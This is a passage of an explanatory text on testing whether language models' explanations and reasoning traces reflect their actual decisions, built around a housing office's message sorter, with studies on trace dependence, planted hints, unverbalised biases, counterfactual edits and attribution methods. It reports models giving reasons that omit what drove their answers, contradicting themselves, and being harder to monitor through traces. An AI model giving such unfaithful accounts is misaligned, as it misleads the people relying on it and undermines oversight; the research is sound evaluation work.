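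In the explanation-first design, the label at least has to come from the explanation. But the second network recovered the right label from human explanations 96.83% of the time without seeing the sentence pair. The wording of an explanation tends to reveal its label, with "implies" indicating entailment and "cannot do both at once" indicating contradiction. A network that opens with one of these phrases may therefore have fixed the label before it generates the reason.

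The same explanation-first system also contradicted itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, took each explanation the system gave and wrote an opposite one, for example by deleting "not". They trained another network to work backwards from the opposite explanation to a sentence that might produce it, then fed that sentence to the system. When the second sentence was "A guy is outside in the snow", the system explained that snowboarding is done outside, but when it was "The guy is outside", the system explained that snowboarding is not done outside. Starting from 9,824 test pairs, they found 1,044 contradictions, or about 443 after they removed duplicates and estimated how many of the new sentences were realistic. They had found none when searching by hand, so an office that only reads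 through a few hundred explanations could easily miss the problem.

A contradiction doesn't prove that either explanation is unfaithful. The researchers point out that a system might detect a dog in an image when asked one question, fail to detect it when asked another, and report both results truthfully. In the snowboarding case, the second network did use the false statement to choose the wrong label, "contradiction". A contradiction reveals a fault in either the reasoning or the reporting, and further work has to establish which. Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, also notes that sound arguments may reassure users without reflecting how the model decided.

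### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Current models commonly write out their reasons in a reasoning trace before answering. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that are part of the computation that produces the answer from traces that rationalise an answer the model had in effect already reached. The two can look identical, so researchers alter the trace and check whether the answer changes.

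Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of reasoning as after five, the other four probably had little effect on it. In the other test, they had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. When the 24% was changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose the wrong answer, 4.67%.

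Their results for five of the question sets appear below. The dependence score is roughly the chance that their interference changed the answer, averaged over all the points where they interfered. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Dependence, cutting | Dependence, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
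| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On easy science questions, the model's answer rarely depended on the trace, but on algebra it often did. The logic puzzles were unusual because the trace influenced many answers but barely improved accuracy. Lanham and colleagues also replaced traces with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and reworded them, which made little difference. So the benefit did not seem to come from extra computing time alone or from information hidden in the phrasing. They caution that a trace has fewer ways of being unfaithful when the answer depends on it, but that nobody can confirm it describes the model's reasoning without independent knowledge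 of that reasoning.

They also found that, on seven of the eight question sets, writing a trace changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. This suggested that better models would give less useful traces.

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, autumn 2026) suggests that this depends on whether the task can be done without writing anything down. Xin had 25 open models track four letters in four numbered boxes through a series of swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each swap. She then replaced one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and checked whether the model continued from it. Among the Qwen3 models, the smallest gave the answer implied by the false step in 16% to 18% of cases, and the largest in 97% to 100%. Part of this difference is competence, because a model that can't track the letters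 can't follow an error correctly either. But among the models that could do the task, larger ones still followed the false step more often when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right up to that point.

When the models had to answer without writing the steps, even the best did no better than chance with four or more swaps, so they needed the trace. With only two swaps, accuracy without the trace rose from 9% in the smallest post-trained Qwen3 model to 58% in the largest. The tasks that are too hard without a trace will probably change as models improve. Xin's largest model has 14 billion parameters, and a much larger one might manage four or eight swaps internally and then stop depending on the written steps.

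Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern on ordinary benchmarks. They took traces that had led Google's Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The false step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation they could explain to task difficulty and very little to the type of error, but the type may matter more than that. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on the hard collection's multistep arithmetic, while verbal errors did so in only 18.6% to 24.2% of cases on its computational tasks, which include multistep arithmetic.

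*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), an analysis of earlier results, found that traces help substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems. Judging the heating message, two sentences about a cold flat, is mostly reading, and a capable model can probably label it without a trace. If so, the steps listed before "urgent" may have had no effect on the label. The trace would be more likely to matter if the office's policy required calculation, such as counting the days without heating and adding points for each vulnerable occupant.

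More capable models remain a concern. Xin cites *MonitorBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, in which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor through their traces. Monitoring worked better, though, when the decisive factors shaped the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

### Influences that go unmentioned

An answer can depend on the model's reasoning trace and also on a factor the trace leaves out. To detect such omissions, researchers ask the model the same question twice, once plainly and once with a hint towards a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks it is B. If the answer changes to B, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions that influence.

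Turpin and colleagues did the early work in 2023, using cues such as worked examples arranged to favour one answer. As Lanham and colleagues describe it, the model's answers followed the bias, but its reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the examples. By Xin's account, Chen and colleagues extended these tests to reasoning models in 2025 and found that the models' reasoning traces could also omit factors that demonstrably drove the answer. Most cues in such experiments concern who is asking, what that person seems to want, or how the material is laid out. For the housing office, the equivalent might be a line in the tenant's file reading "complains often".

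A model may acknowledge an influence in its reasoning trace but not in its final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged planted hints in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its final answers. Step-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale both did so in 97.8% of traces, but in only 3.0% and 5.3% of answers, respectively. The gap was smaller for Qwen3.5-27B (99.3% of traces and 79.9% of answers) and DeepSeek-R1 (95.5% and 72.5%). These rates are rough because they come from keyword matching, and a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. Still, an office that keeps the final answer and discards the trace may lose the only text in which the influence appears.

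Planted cues can only test for influences that researchers have thought of in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences nobody had specified. They call a factor an unverbalised bias if it shifts a model's decisions but rarely appears in the model's stated reasons. "Bias" here means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

Their procedure begins with a language model that reads 30 sample cases and proposes factors that might matter, without seeing any decisions. For each factor, a model writes two versions of every case tested, one with the factor stronger and one with it weaker or absent. The system under test decides both. Only pairs with different decisions count as evidence, and the question is whether they lean one way. If *b* pairs flip in one direction and *c* in the other, the usual test statistic (McNemar's) is

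$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Suppose the housing office tries this on 1,000 messages, each in a formal and an informal version. In 50 pairs only the formal version is marked urgent, and in 20 only the informal one. Formality then raises the rate of "urgent" by 3 percentage points, and the statistic is 900/70, or about 12.9. If formality had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in twenty. If the office tests 20 factors, it needs a stricter threshold of about 9.1, which this result still exceeds. Finally, the office reads the explanations for the 70 pairs in which the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as unverbalised if it is cited in at most 30% of such pairs, which here means 21 or fewer.

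The procedure was applied to seven models from 2025 and three kinds of decision: job interviews (1,336 cases), loans (2,500) and university admissions (1,500). In hiring, five of the seven models favoured female candidates without citing gender. In the loan task, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often, and those suggesting proficient English 4.8 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

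A loan officer who saw only one of those two explanations would find it acceptable, because the ratio was real and relevant. The officer would have to compare the two to see that the ratio did not determine the decision by itself.

The shifts are small, and about a third of those detected have confidence intervals that include zero. Changing a name or a sentence can also alter more than the intended factor. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors for this reason, but some confounded factors may have passed it. The procedure still seems reasonably good at detecting the biases it tests for. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a secret bias and keep it out of its reasoning, the procedure detected 85% of the cases. However, it can only test factors that the first model proposes.

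A model that says more about its reasons is not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, but Grok sometimes did so only to dismiss race as irrelevant. Even a dismissal counts as a mention, so Grok may be less transparent than its rate suggests. Training for reasoning did not clearly help either. On the loan task, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had as many unverbalised biases as a comparable model without that training.

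### A better way to ask about the heating message

The office should leave the sorter's normal procedure alone and save everything it received and produced: the instructions, the date, the tenant's details, the message, any trace, the label and, if available, the probabilities. It can then put the complete record into a fresh conversation with the same model and ask something like this:

> The sorter chose "urgent" rather than "routine". For each item below, state whether it pushed towards "urgent", pushed towards "routine" or made no difference: the heating is still broken; a repair visit failed; there is a baby in the home; it is January; the wording and tone of the message; the tenant's name and file; the office's instructions; anything else. Quote the words that support each answer, or write "not in the text". Then give the smallest change that would have produced "routine". If you cannot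 tell, say so.

The question specifies the contrast, so the model is less likely to list everything that is bad about a cold flat. It includes factors that a polite explanation would leave out, but doesn't reveal which one the officer suspects, because that would cue the model. Asking for quotations lets the officer separate what the tenant wrote from what the model added.

One reply isn't enough. Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that self-explanations vary between runs and that models are sensitive to trivial changes in a prompt. The office might ask ten times, with the items in a different order each time. Suppose the baby appears as a reason in all ten replies and January in four. The calculation behind the label was the same throughout, so at least some of the replies are wrong about January. The agreement about the baby is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can give the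 same plausible reason every time even if it didn't affect the label.

The office should also ask the question with the labels swapped, as if the sorter had chosen "routine". If the model then answers that the failed visit counted towards "routine" because somebody is already dealing with the problem, it is generating reasons for whichever label it is given.

If the office can change the sorter, it can split the decision into smaller questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), had models answer sub-questions separately and then combine the answers. Inserted errors changed the final answer more often than with an ordinary reasoning trace, so the model was relying more on what it had written. For the tenant's message, the office could ask the model in separate calls whether the heating works now, whether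 anyone in the home is vulnerable to cold, and what the season is at that address. A final call would choose the label from those answers alone. The tenant's tone could still affect the answers to the sub-questions, but it could no longer affect the label directly.

Even so, the sorter that reacts to failed visits may well mark the baby as decisive and the failed visit as irrelevant. But that answer is specific enough for the office to check by deleting the visit from the message and running the sorter again.

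## Testing a stated reason by predicting and editing

Suppose that, according to the sorter's answer, the baby was decisive and the failed visit was irrelevant. Both are claims about what the sorter would do with a different message, so the office can check them by sending it one. Anyone who can submit text and read the label can run the tests below, without access to the parameters. The tests all assume that a true account of why the sorter chose "urgent" should help predict when it will choose a different label.

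### Running the edit that the model proposes

The officer's question ended by asking for the smallest change that would have produced "routine". The office can test the reply in three steps:

1. The sorter labels the original message.
2. The same model receives the message and its label, and rewrites the message to reverse the label, changing as little as possible.
3. A fresh session labels the rewritten message without seeing the original, because an earlier label in the conversation could sway the new one.

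The flip rate is the share of edits that change the label. If the office tries this on 200 messages and the label changes for 120 of them, the flip rate is 60%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran this test on film reviews and on sentence pairs from e-SNLI, using ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model reversed its own label 4% of the time and the largest 89%. For the Qwen models, the rate rose from 12% for the smallest to 87% for the largest. On the sentence pairs, the rates were 20% and 51% for the smallest models and 89% and 94% for the largest.

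Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the model to list the decisive words first and then edit only those. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. They conclude that this method lowers the flip rate, but their tables show little difference on average. Across all models and both tasks, the rate is 63%, against 62% for the plain request and 65% for a request in the same conversation as the label.

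A high flip rate is easy to get if the size of the edit doesn't matter. "The heating works and we are all well, thank you" would get "routine" from almost any sorter, but it wouldn't tell the neighbour at what point the sorter's answer switches. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how much further models' edits go than they need to. They chose tasks small enough to list every possible input, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. They asked each model for a prediction on every combination and so found the nearest input at which its answer changed.

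When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but its changes were larger than needed by 16%, 42% and 50% of the full width of the data. Asked to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, the models usually made changes too small to reverse the answer. On the income task, the average success rate of the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the nearest reversing input in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9%.

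Kalyvas and colleagues report that their edits stayed close to the original text. This is consistent with overshooting, because they measured the distance to the original rather than to the smallest edit that would have worked, and a short edit could still be larger than necessary. Their task also needed less self-knowledge, since replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" in a film review would change the label given by nearly any competent model. The office could test whether the sorter has any self-knowledge by having a different model write edits for the same messages and comparing the two flip rates.

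### Adding a reason and looking for it in the explanation

The office can also make the change itself and check whether the new explanation reflects it. It might start with "Our heating has been off since Sunday and the baby is cold", which the sorter labels routine, and add "The heating man came but didn't fix it." The label changes to urgent. If the new explanation mentions only the cold baby, it omits the sentence that changed the label.

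Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, automated the search for such insertions. They trained a model to propose short additions to a text and tried four candidates at each of four random positions. In one case, the first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second read "A tall person in a suit." The system under test labelled the pair neutral. With "blue" inserted before "suit", it switched to contradiction, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the colour.

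The researchers tested four designs built on T5, a small, old language model. The insertions, together with randomly chosen adjectives and adverbs, exposed an omission in 31% to 37% of e-SNLI test cases, depending on the design. They did so in 49% to 59% of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and in 43% to 52% of cases where the system had to pick the sentence that defies common sense. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary explanations are unfaithful, because the program looks for one damaging insertion per case, and a longer search would probably find more.

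This test works like the planted-cue experiments, except that a program searches for ordinary words that happen to affect the label. An inserted word could also change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues presume that this is rare but did not test it.

They also tested in the opposite direction, by building a new input from the stated reason. For another pair labelled neutral, the explanation was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." They turned its two halves into a new pair, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and the system labelled it entailment. So the stated reason was not enough to produce the original label. On the task about sentences that defy common sense, 23% to 40% of explanations failed this test.

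An explanation can pass the inserted-reason test by repeating the whole message, since that includes the inserted word. The test only detects missing reasons, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for giving reasons the sorter didn't use.

### Comparing what matters with what gets mentioned

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) check for both errors. They examine concepts, such as a job applicant's gender, instead of single words. For each concept, they estimate how much it changes the answers and how often the explanations cite it, then compare the two.

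In their opening example, they ask GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman is better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, citing traits, skills and age. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

The full procedure uses a second language model to list the concepts in a question and to write versions in which one concept is different or missing. The model under test answers each version 50 times. If *P* is the distribution of its answers to an edited version and *Q* the distribution for the original, the change is

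$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

which is 0 when the edit leaves the probabilities as they were. The causal effect of a concept is the average of this quantity over its edits. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and the rates at which the explanations cite each concept. It runs from −1 to 1.

Take the sorter that reacts to failed visits, with an original probability of 0.88 for "urgent". All the numbers are illustrative.

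| Fact removed | Probability of "urgent" afterwards | Causal effect | Explanations citing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed visit (the heating is still broken) | 0.30 | 0.91 | 5% |
| The baby | 0.88 | 0.00 | 100% |
| January | 0.80 | 0.03 | 60% |

The correlation is −0.92, so the explanations cite the facts almost in reverse order of their effect. A correlation based on only three facts is unreliable, which is why Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

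On 30 questions designed to elicit social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for the highest score), so the ranking is uncertain. In one medical question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice and refuses food in hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment, but no explanation mentioned it. Nearly all of them mentioned her vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

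Some omissions may come from safety training. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The GPT models almost always chose "undetermined" and gave the ambiguity of the question as their reason. When the researchers removed the references to wealth and left the question just as ambiguous, both models frequently picked the man who had asked for help. Wealth had evidently contributed to the refusal, though the explanations didn't mention it. GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations correctly cited one other influential concept, so an office that buys a system based on the score alone could miss the omission it cares about.

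### Predicting the sorter with and without the explanation

For the faithfulness row of the office's acceptance table, readers predict the sorter's labels with or without an explanation. This tests what researchers call simulatability.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, define a normalised gain. If *A* is the share of correct predictions,

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

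Suppose readers correctly predict 70% of the sorter's labels without explanations and 79% with them. The explanations added 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the normalised gain is 30%. A rise from 90% to 99% is also 9 points, but the normalised gain is 90% because only 10 points were possible. A gain of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain means they misled readers.

The researchers tested 18 models from 2025 on seven datasets, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. They paired each case with another real case that differed from it in at most two features, which avoids the artificial wording that many edited cases have. Each model answered the question for the first case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for the second case, before and after seeing the explanation. The test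 covered 7,000 pairs.

Explanations raised accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. On average, no model's explanations met either of the housing office's illustrative thresholds, 85% accuracy and a lead of 15 points, although the tasks and readers were different from the office's.

The normalised gain also varied widely around this average. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where the explanations of one mid-sized model, Gemma 3 12B, produced a gain of −30.4%. For the ten models whose rates the paper lists, all five readers predicted wrongly in 6% to 15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose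 to swerve into the men.

It is harder to tell where the gain comes from. Without explanations, the readers predicted too often that an answer would change. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and with explanations this fell to 18%. Part of the gain may therefore come from correcting the readers' tendency to predict too many changes. The two strongest readers gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

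Mayne, Kang and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 28.0% to 33.2%, depending on the model family, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. So a good argument for the answer helps a reader almost as much when another model writes it, and only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the gain depend on the model explaining itself. A positive gain therefore doesn't show that the office's sorter has reported on its own decision. The office should include an explanation by another model as a comparison.

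Others have used the same before-and-after design on ordinary questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) keeps a passage fixed and changes the question about it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, use both people and models as readers. They point out that a gain near zero may only mean the readers were already predicting well without help.

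### Whether larger models do better

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size. Kalyvas and colleagues call it the strongest determinant of explanation quality and estimate that each doubling in size adds about 12 points to the flip rate, while Mayne, Kang and colleagues report mixed trends.

Among small models, normalised gain rises with size in both the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. In Qwen 3 it continues to rise steadily, from 11.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 35.6% at 32 billion. In Gemma 3 it doubles from 17.5% at 1 billion to 36.5% at 4 billion, but the two larger models score slightly lower. Commercial models show no clear trend. Claude Haiku 4.5 reaches 26.8%, the larger Sonnet 33.8% and the largest, Opus, 28.4%.

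The flip rates flatten too, although the average of 12 points per doubling hides this. Between 32 and 72 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with the plain request goes from 92% to 94% on reviews and from 95% to 94% on sentence pairs. Some flattening is inevitable so close to 100%. At the low end, a model that reverses its label in 3% of reviews may be too weak to carry out the edit, so much of the trend could reflect general competence.

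Stronger models show no advantage in stricter tests. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success at finding minimal edits. In Matton and colleagues' study, the oldest model scored highest, though the margins of error were wide. An office with a very small sorter can reasonably expect better explanations from a larger one, but beyond a modest size, these studies give it little reason to pay for a still larger one to get more faithful explanations.

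### Consistency is not the same as faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of this sort measure a model's self-consistency rather than its faithfulness, because they only compare outputs with other outputs. On their account, consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might compute its label in one way and generate its explanation in another, and the two could still agree on every message anyone tries.

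They also ran seven earlier tests on the same 11 open models, and the results differed widely. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 100% on two tests of reasoning traces and 0% on three others, because the researchers' changes hardly affected it.

The tests can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different properties. One passes a model if its answer stays the same when the trace is reworded, and another passes it if its answer changes when a mistake is inserted into the trace. A model that ignores its trace will therefore pass the first and fail the second. This is a good reason not to average the scores.

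The main objection depends on what the explanation claims. "The baby made the difference" is a claim about the input, and the office tests it directly when it deletes the mention of the baby and runs the sorter again. "The sorter first inferred that the heating was off and then considered the infant" is a claim about internal steps, which no set of questions and answers can confirm. Mayne, Kang and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps predict behaviour. Being able to predict the sorter's behaviour may be enough for the neighbour, but not for an engineer who has to repair it.

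### Random variation and trivial edits

Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticize tests based on edits, which they argue rest on three assumptions: that models which give the same answers reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning is similar, and that each part of the input contributes independently. In their view, language models violate all three. The same prompt can produce different answers, a missing comma can change a label, and a model may keep answering from stored knowledge after an edit removes the relevant words. Unnatural edits can also make a model refuse to answer.

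The first problem arises if the office runs each version only once. Suppose the sorter picks its label at random, with a 0.88 probability of "urgent". Even an edit with no effect would then appear to turn "urgent" into "routine" in about 11 of every 100 single comparisons (0.88 × 0.12).

The remedy is to run each version many times and compare the rates. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, take 30 responses per prompt. In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The researchers suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it appeared in only 1 of 30. In their evaluation data, an edit counts as having an effect only if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it changes the rate by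 15 or less. They exclude edits that fall in between, which makes the verdicts reliable but ignores moderate influences.

Random variation can't explain most of the failures either. Mayne, Kang and colleagues ran two of their models repeatedly and calculated how well a reader could do by always predicting the model's most likely answer. The normalised gain would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% using the explanations. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of the edits that had failed to reverse its answer failed under every wording.

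Because trivial changes can also move the probability, the test needs a control. If removing the mention of the baby lowers the probability by 10 points, the office should also delete a comma, or swap "cold" for "chilly", and see how far the probability moves before attributing the drop to the baby. Testing one fact at a time also assumes that the facts act independently, which is false when either of two facts is enough by itself. If the sorter marks a message urgent for either a failed visit or a cold baby, removing only one changes nothing, and the office would wrongly conclude that neither matters. It also has to test removing both together.

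Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer to judge explanations partly by whether they help people act. But they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the office would still have to test for faithfulness.

### A false reason that passes

Suppose the sorter that reacts to failed visits gives this explanation: "The message is urgent because a baby is in an unheated home in January. If the heating man had fixed the heating, it would have been routine." The office changes only "but he didn't fix it" to "and he fixed it" and runs the message in a fresh session. The sorter now labels it "routine". Because this small edit changed the label as predicted, the explanation counts as a success in the flip rate.

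The explanation is still unfaithful. The edit removed two facts at once, because a successful repair means both that the heating works and that the visit didn't fail. The sorter responded to the failed visit, not to the infant or the unheated home.

The same false reason could score well on simulatability. Suppose the office draws 200 test messages from its old mail. In 100 of them the heating works, and the sorter marks them all routine. The other 100 report a baby in an unheated home. Of these, 90 were sent after a failed visit, and the sorter marks only those 90 urgent. A reader who believes the explanation predicts "urgent" for every message about a baby in an unheated home and "routine" for the rest, and is right about 190 of the 200, or 95%. Readers without the explanation might do nearly as well by common sense, so comparing the two groups would give some warning, but it wouldn't reveal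 what the sorter responds to.

The message "Our heating has been off since Sunday and the baby is cold" would reveal it, because it mentions the broken heating and the baby but not the visit. However, somebody has to think of writing it. Matton and colleagues assume that each concept can change while the others stay fixed, and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. A helper model asked to list the concepts in the tenant's message might well treat "the repair failed" and "the heating is off" as one concept. The office knows its own mail better, so it can list the facts that usually appear together and write test messages that contain one without the other.

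## Measuring which parts of the input mattered

If the office has only three facts to separate, it can write a version of the message for every combination of them, because there are just eight. Take a sorter that responds to the negation in "didn't fix it" (N), the sentence about the baby (B) and the January date (J), and suppose it gives "urgent" these illustrative probabilities:

| Parts present | none | N | B | J | N, B | N, J | B, J | N, B, J |
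|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "urgent" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

An officer can't do much with eight numbers, and a message with twenty parts would have more than a million. Attribution methods condense these numbers into one score per part, which measures how much that part contributed to the output. Methods differ in how they do this, so their scores can disagree even when they describe the same behaviour.

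### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

The simplest method is to delete one part and see how far the probability falls. If *P* is the full set of parts and *v*(*S*) is the probability when only the parts in *S* are present, the leave-one-out score of part *i* is

$$v(P) - v(P \setminus \{i\})$$

For the heating message, this gives 0.60 for the negation, 0.40 for the baby and 0.30 for January. The office needs one run on the whole message and one with each part removed. It also needs an interface that returns probabilities, because the top label stays "urgent" without the date and so wouldn't show the date's effect.

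The three scores add up to 1.30, although the three parts together raise the probability by only 0.80, from 0.10 to 0.90. The difference comes from interaction between the parts. Added alone to the stripped message, the negation raises the probability by 0.20, the baby by 0.10 and January not at all. The remaining 0.50 comes from pairs, beyond what each part adds alone: 0.20 from the negation and the baby, 0.20 from the negation and January, and 0.10 from the baby and January. This is reasonable, since the month hardly matters if nothing is wrong with the heating and nobody is cold.

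When the office deletes the negation, it loses the negation's own 0.20 and the bonuses of both pairs that include it, a total of 0.60. When it deletes the baby, it loses the bonus for the negation–baby pair again. Leave-one-out therefore counts every pair's bonus twice, and the second count, 0.50, is the difference between 1.30 and 0.80.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of how cooperating players should divide a joint profit, split each shared bonus instead. With *n* parts, the value of part *i* is

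$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is the same as adding the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much part *i* adds. Three parts can be added in six orders. The negation comes first in two of them and adds 0.20, comes second in two and adds 0.40, and comes last in two and adds 0.60, so its average is 0.40. The average is 0.25 for the baby and 0.15 for January, and the three values sum to 0.80.

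Computing exact values requires running the system on all 2<sup>*n*</sup> versions of the input, so programs usually estimate them from a sample. SHAP is the best-known family of such estimates.

Which score to use depends on the question. The leave-one-out score measures what would have happened without the date, which is that the probability would have been 0.30 lower. An officer who used January's Shapley value of 0.15 instead would underestimate the effect by half. Shapley values suit a report that has to divide the whole increase among the parts without counting anything twice.

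### Fitting a simple model to many deletions

LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, explains a prediction by fitting a simpler model in its neighbourhood. For text, the program makes many versions of the message with random words missing, gets a probability for each, and looks for the weights *w* that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\Bigl[v(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Bigr]^2$$

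Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if part *i* is present in version *z* and 0 if it is missing, and π(*z*) gives more influence to versions closer to the original. The program normally keeps only a few parts, and their weights serve as the scores.

The scores depend on which versions count as close to the original. If all eight versions of the heating message have equal influence, the fit gives 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, which match the Shapley values here because the parts interact only in pairs. If only the original and the three versions with one part missing have any influence, the fit gives the leave-one-out scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that sampling adds further uncertainty, so two runs of LIME on the same message can disagree.

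Now suppose the office attaches the tenant's whole file, about a hundred sentences. Leave-one-out would need about a hundred runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce this by deleting random sets of sentences, each sentence having an even chance of staying in, and recording the probability *p* of the original response each time. They then fit a linear model to the log-odds:

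$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{k}\Bigl[\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} - b - \sum_i w_i v_{ki}\Bigr]^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

In this formula *v<sub>ki</sub>* records whether sentence *i* was present in run *k*. Log-odds are easier to fit with a straight line than probabilities are, because they are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. The last term, the LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and it means that few runs are needed. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

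Without the penalty, fitting the model to the eight versions of the heating message gives weights of 2.10 for the negation, 1.40 for the baby and 0.79 for January. The model comes within 0.08 of every probability in the table, even though it has no term for interactions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged such scores by how well they predict the effects of further deletions. They measured how far the log-probability of the response fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random deletions. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two small open models, ContextCite using 32 model runs matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on gradients, attention and similarity of meaning.

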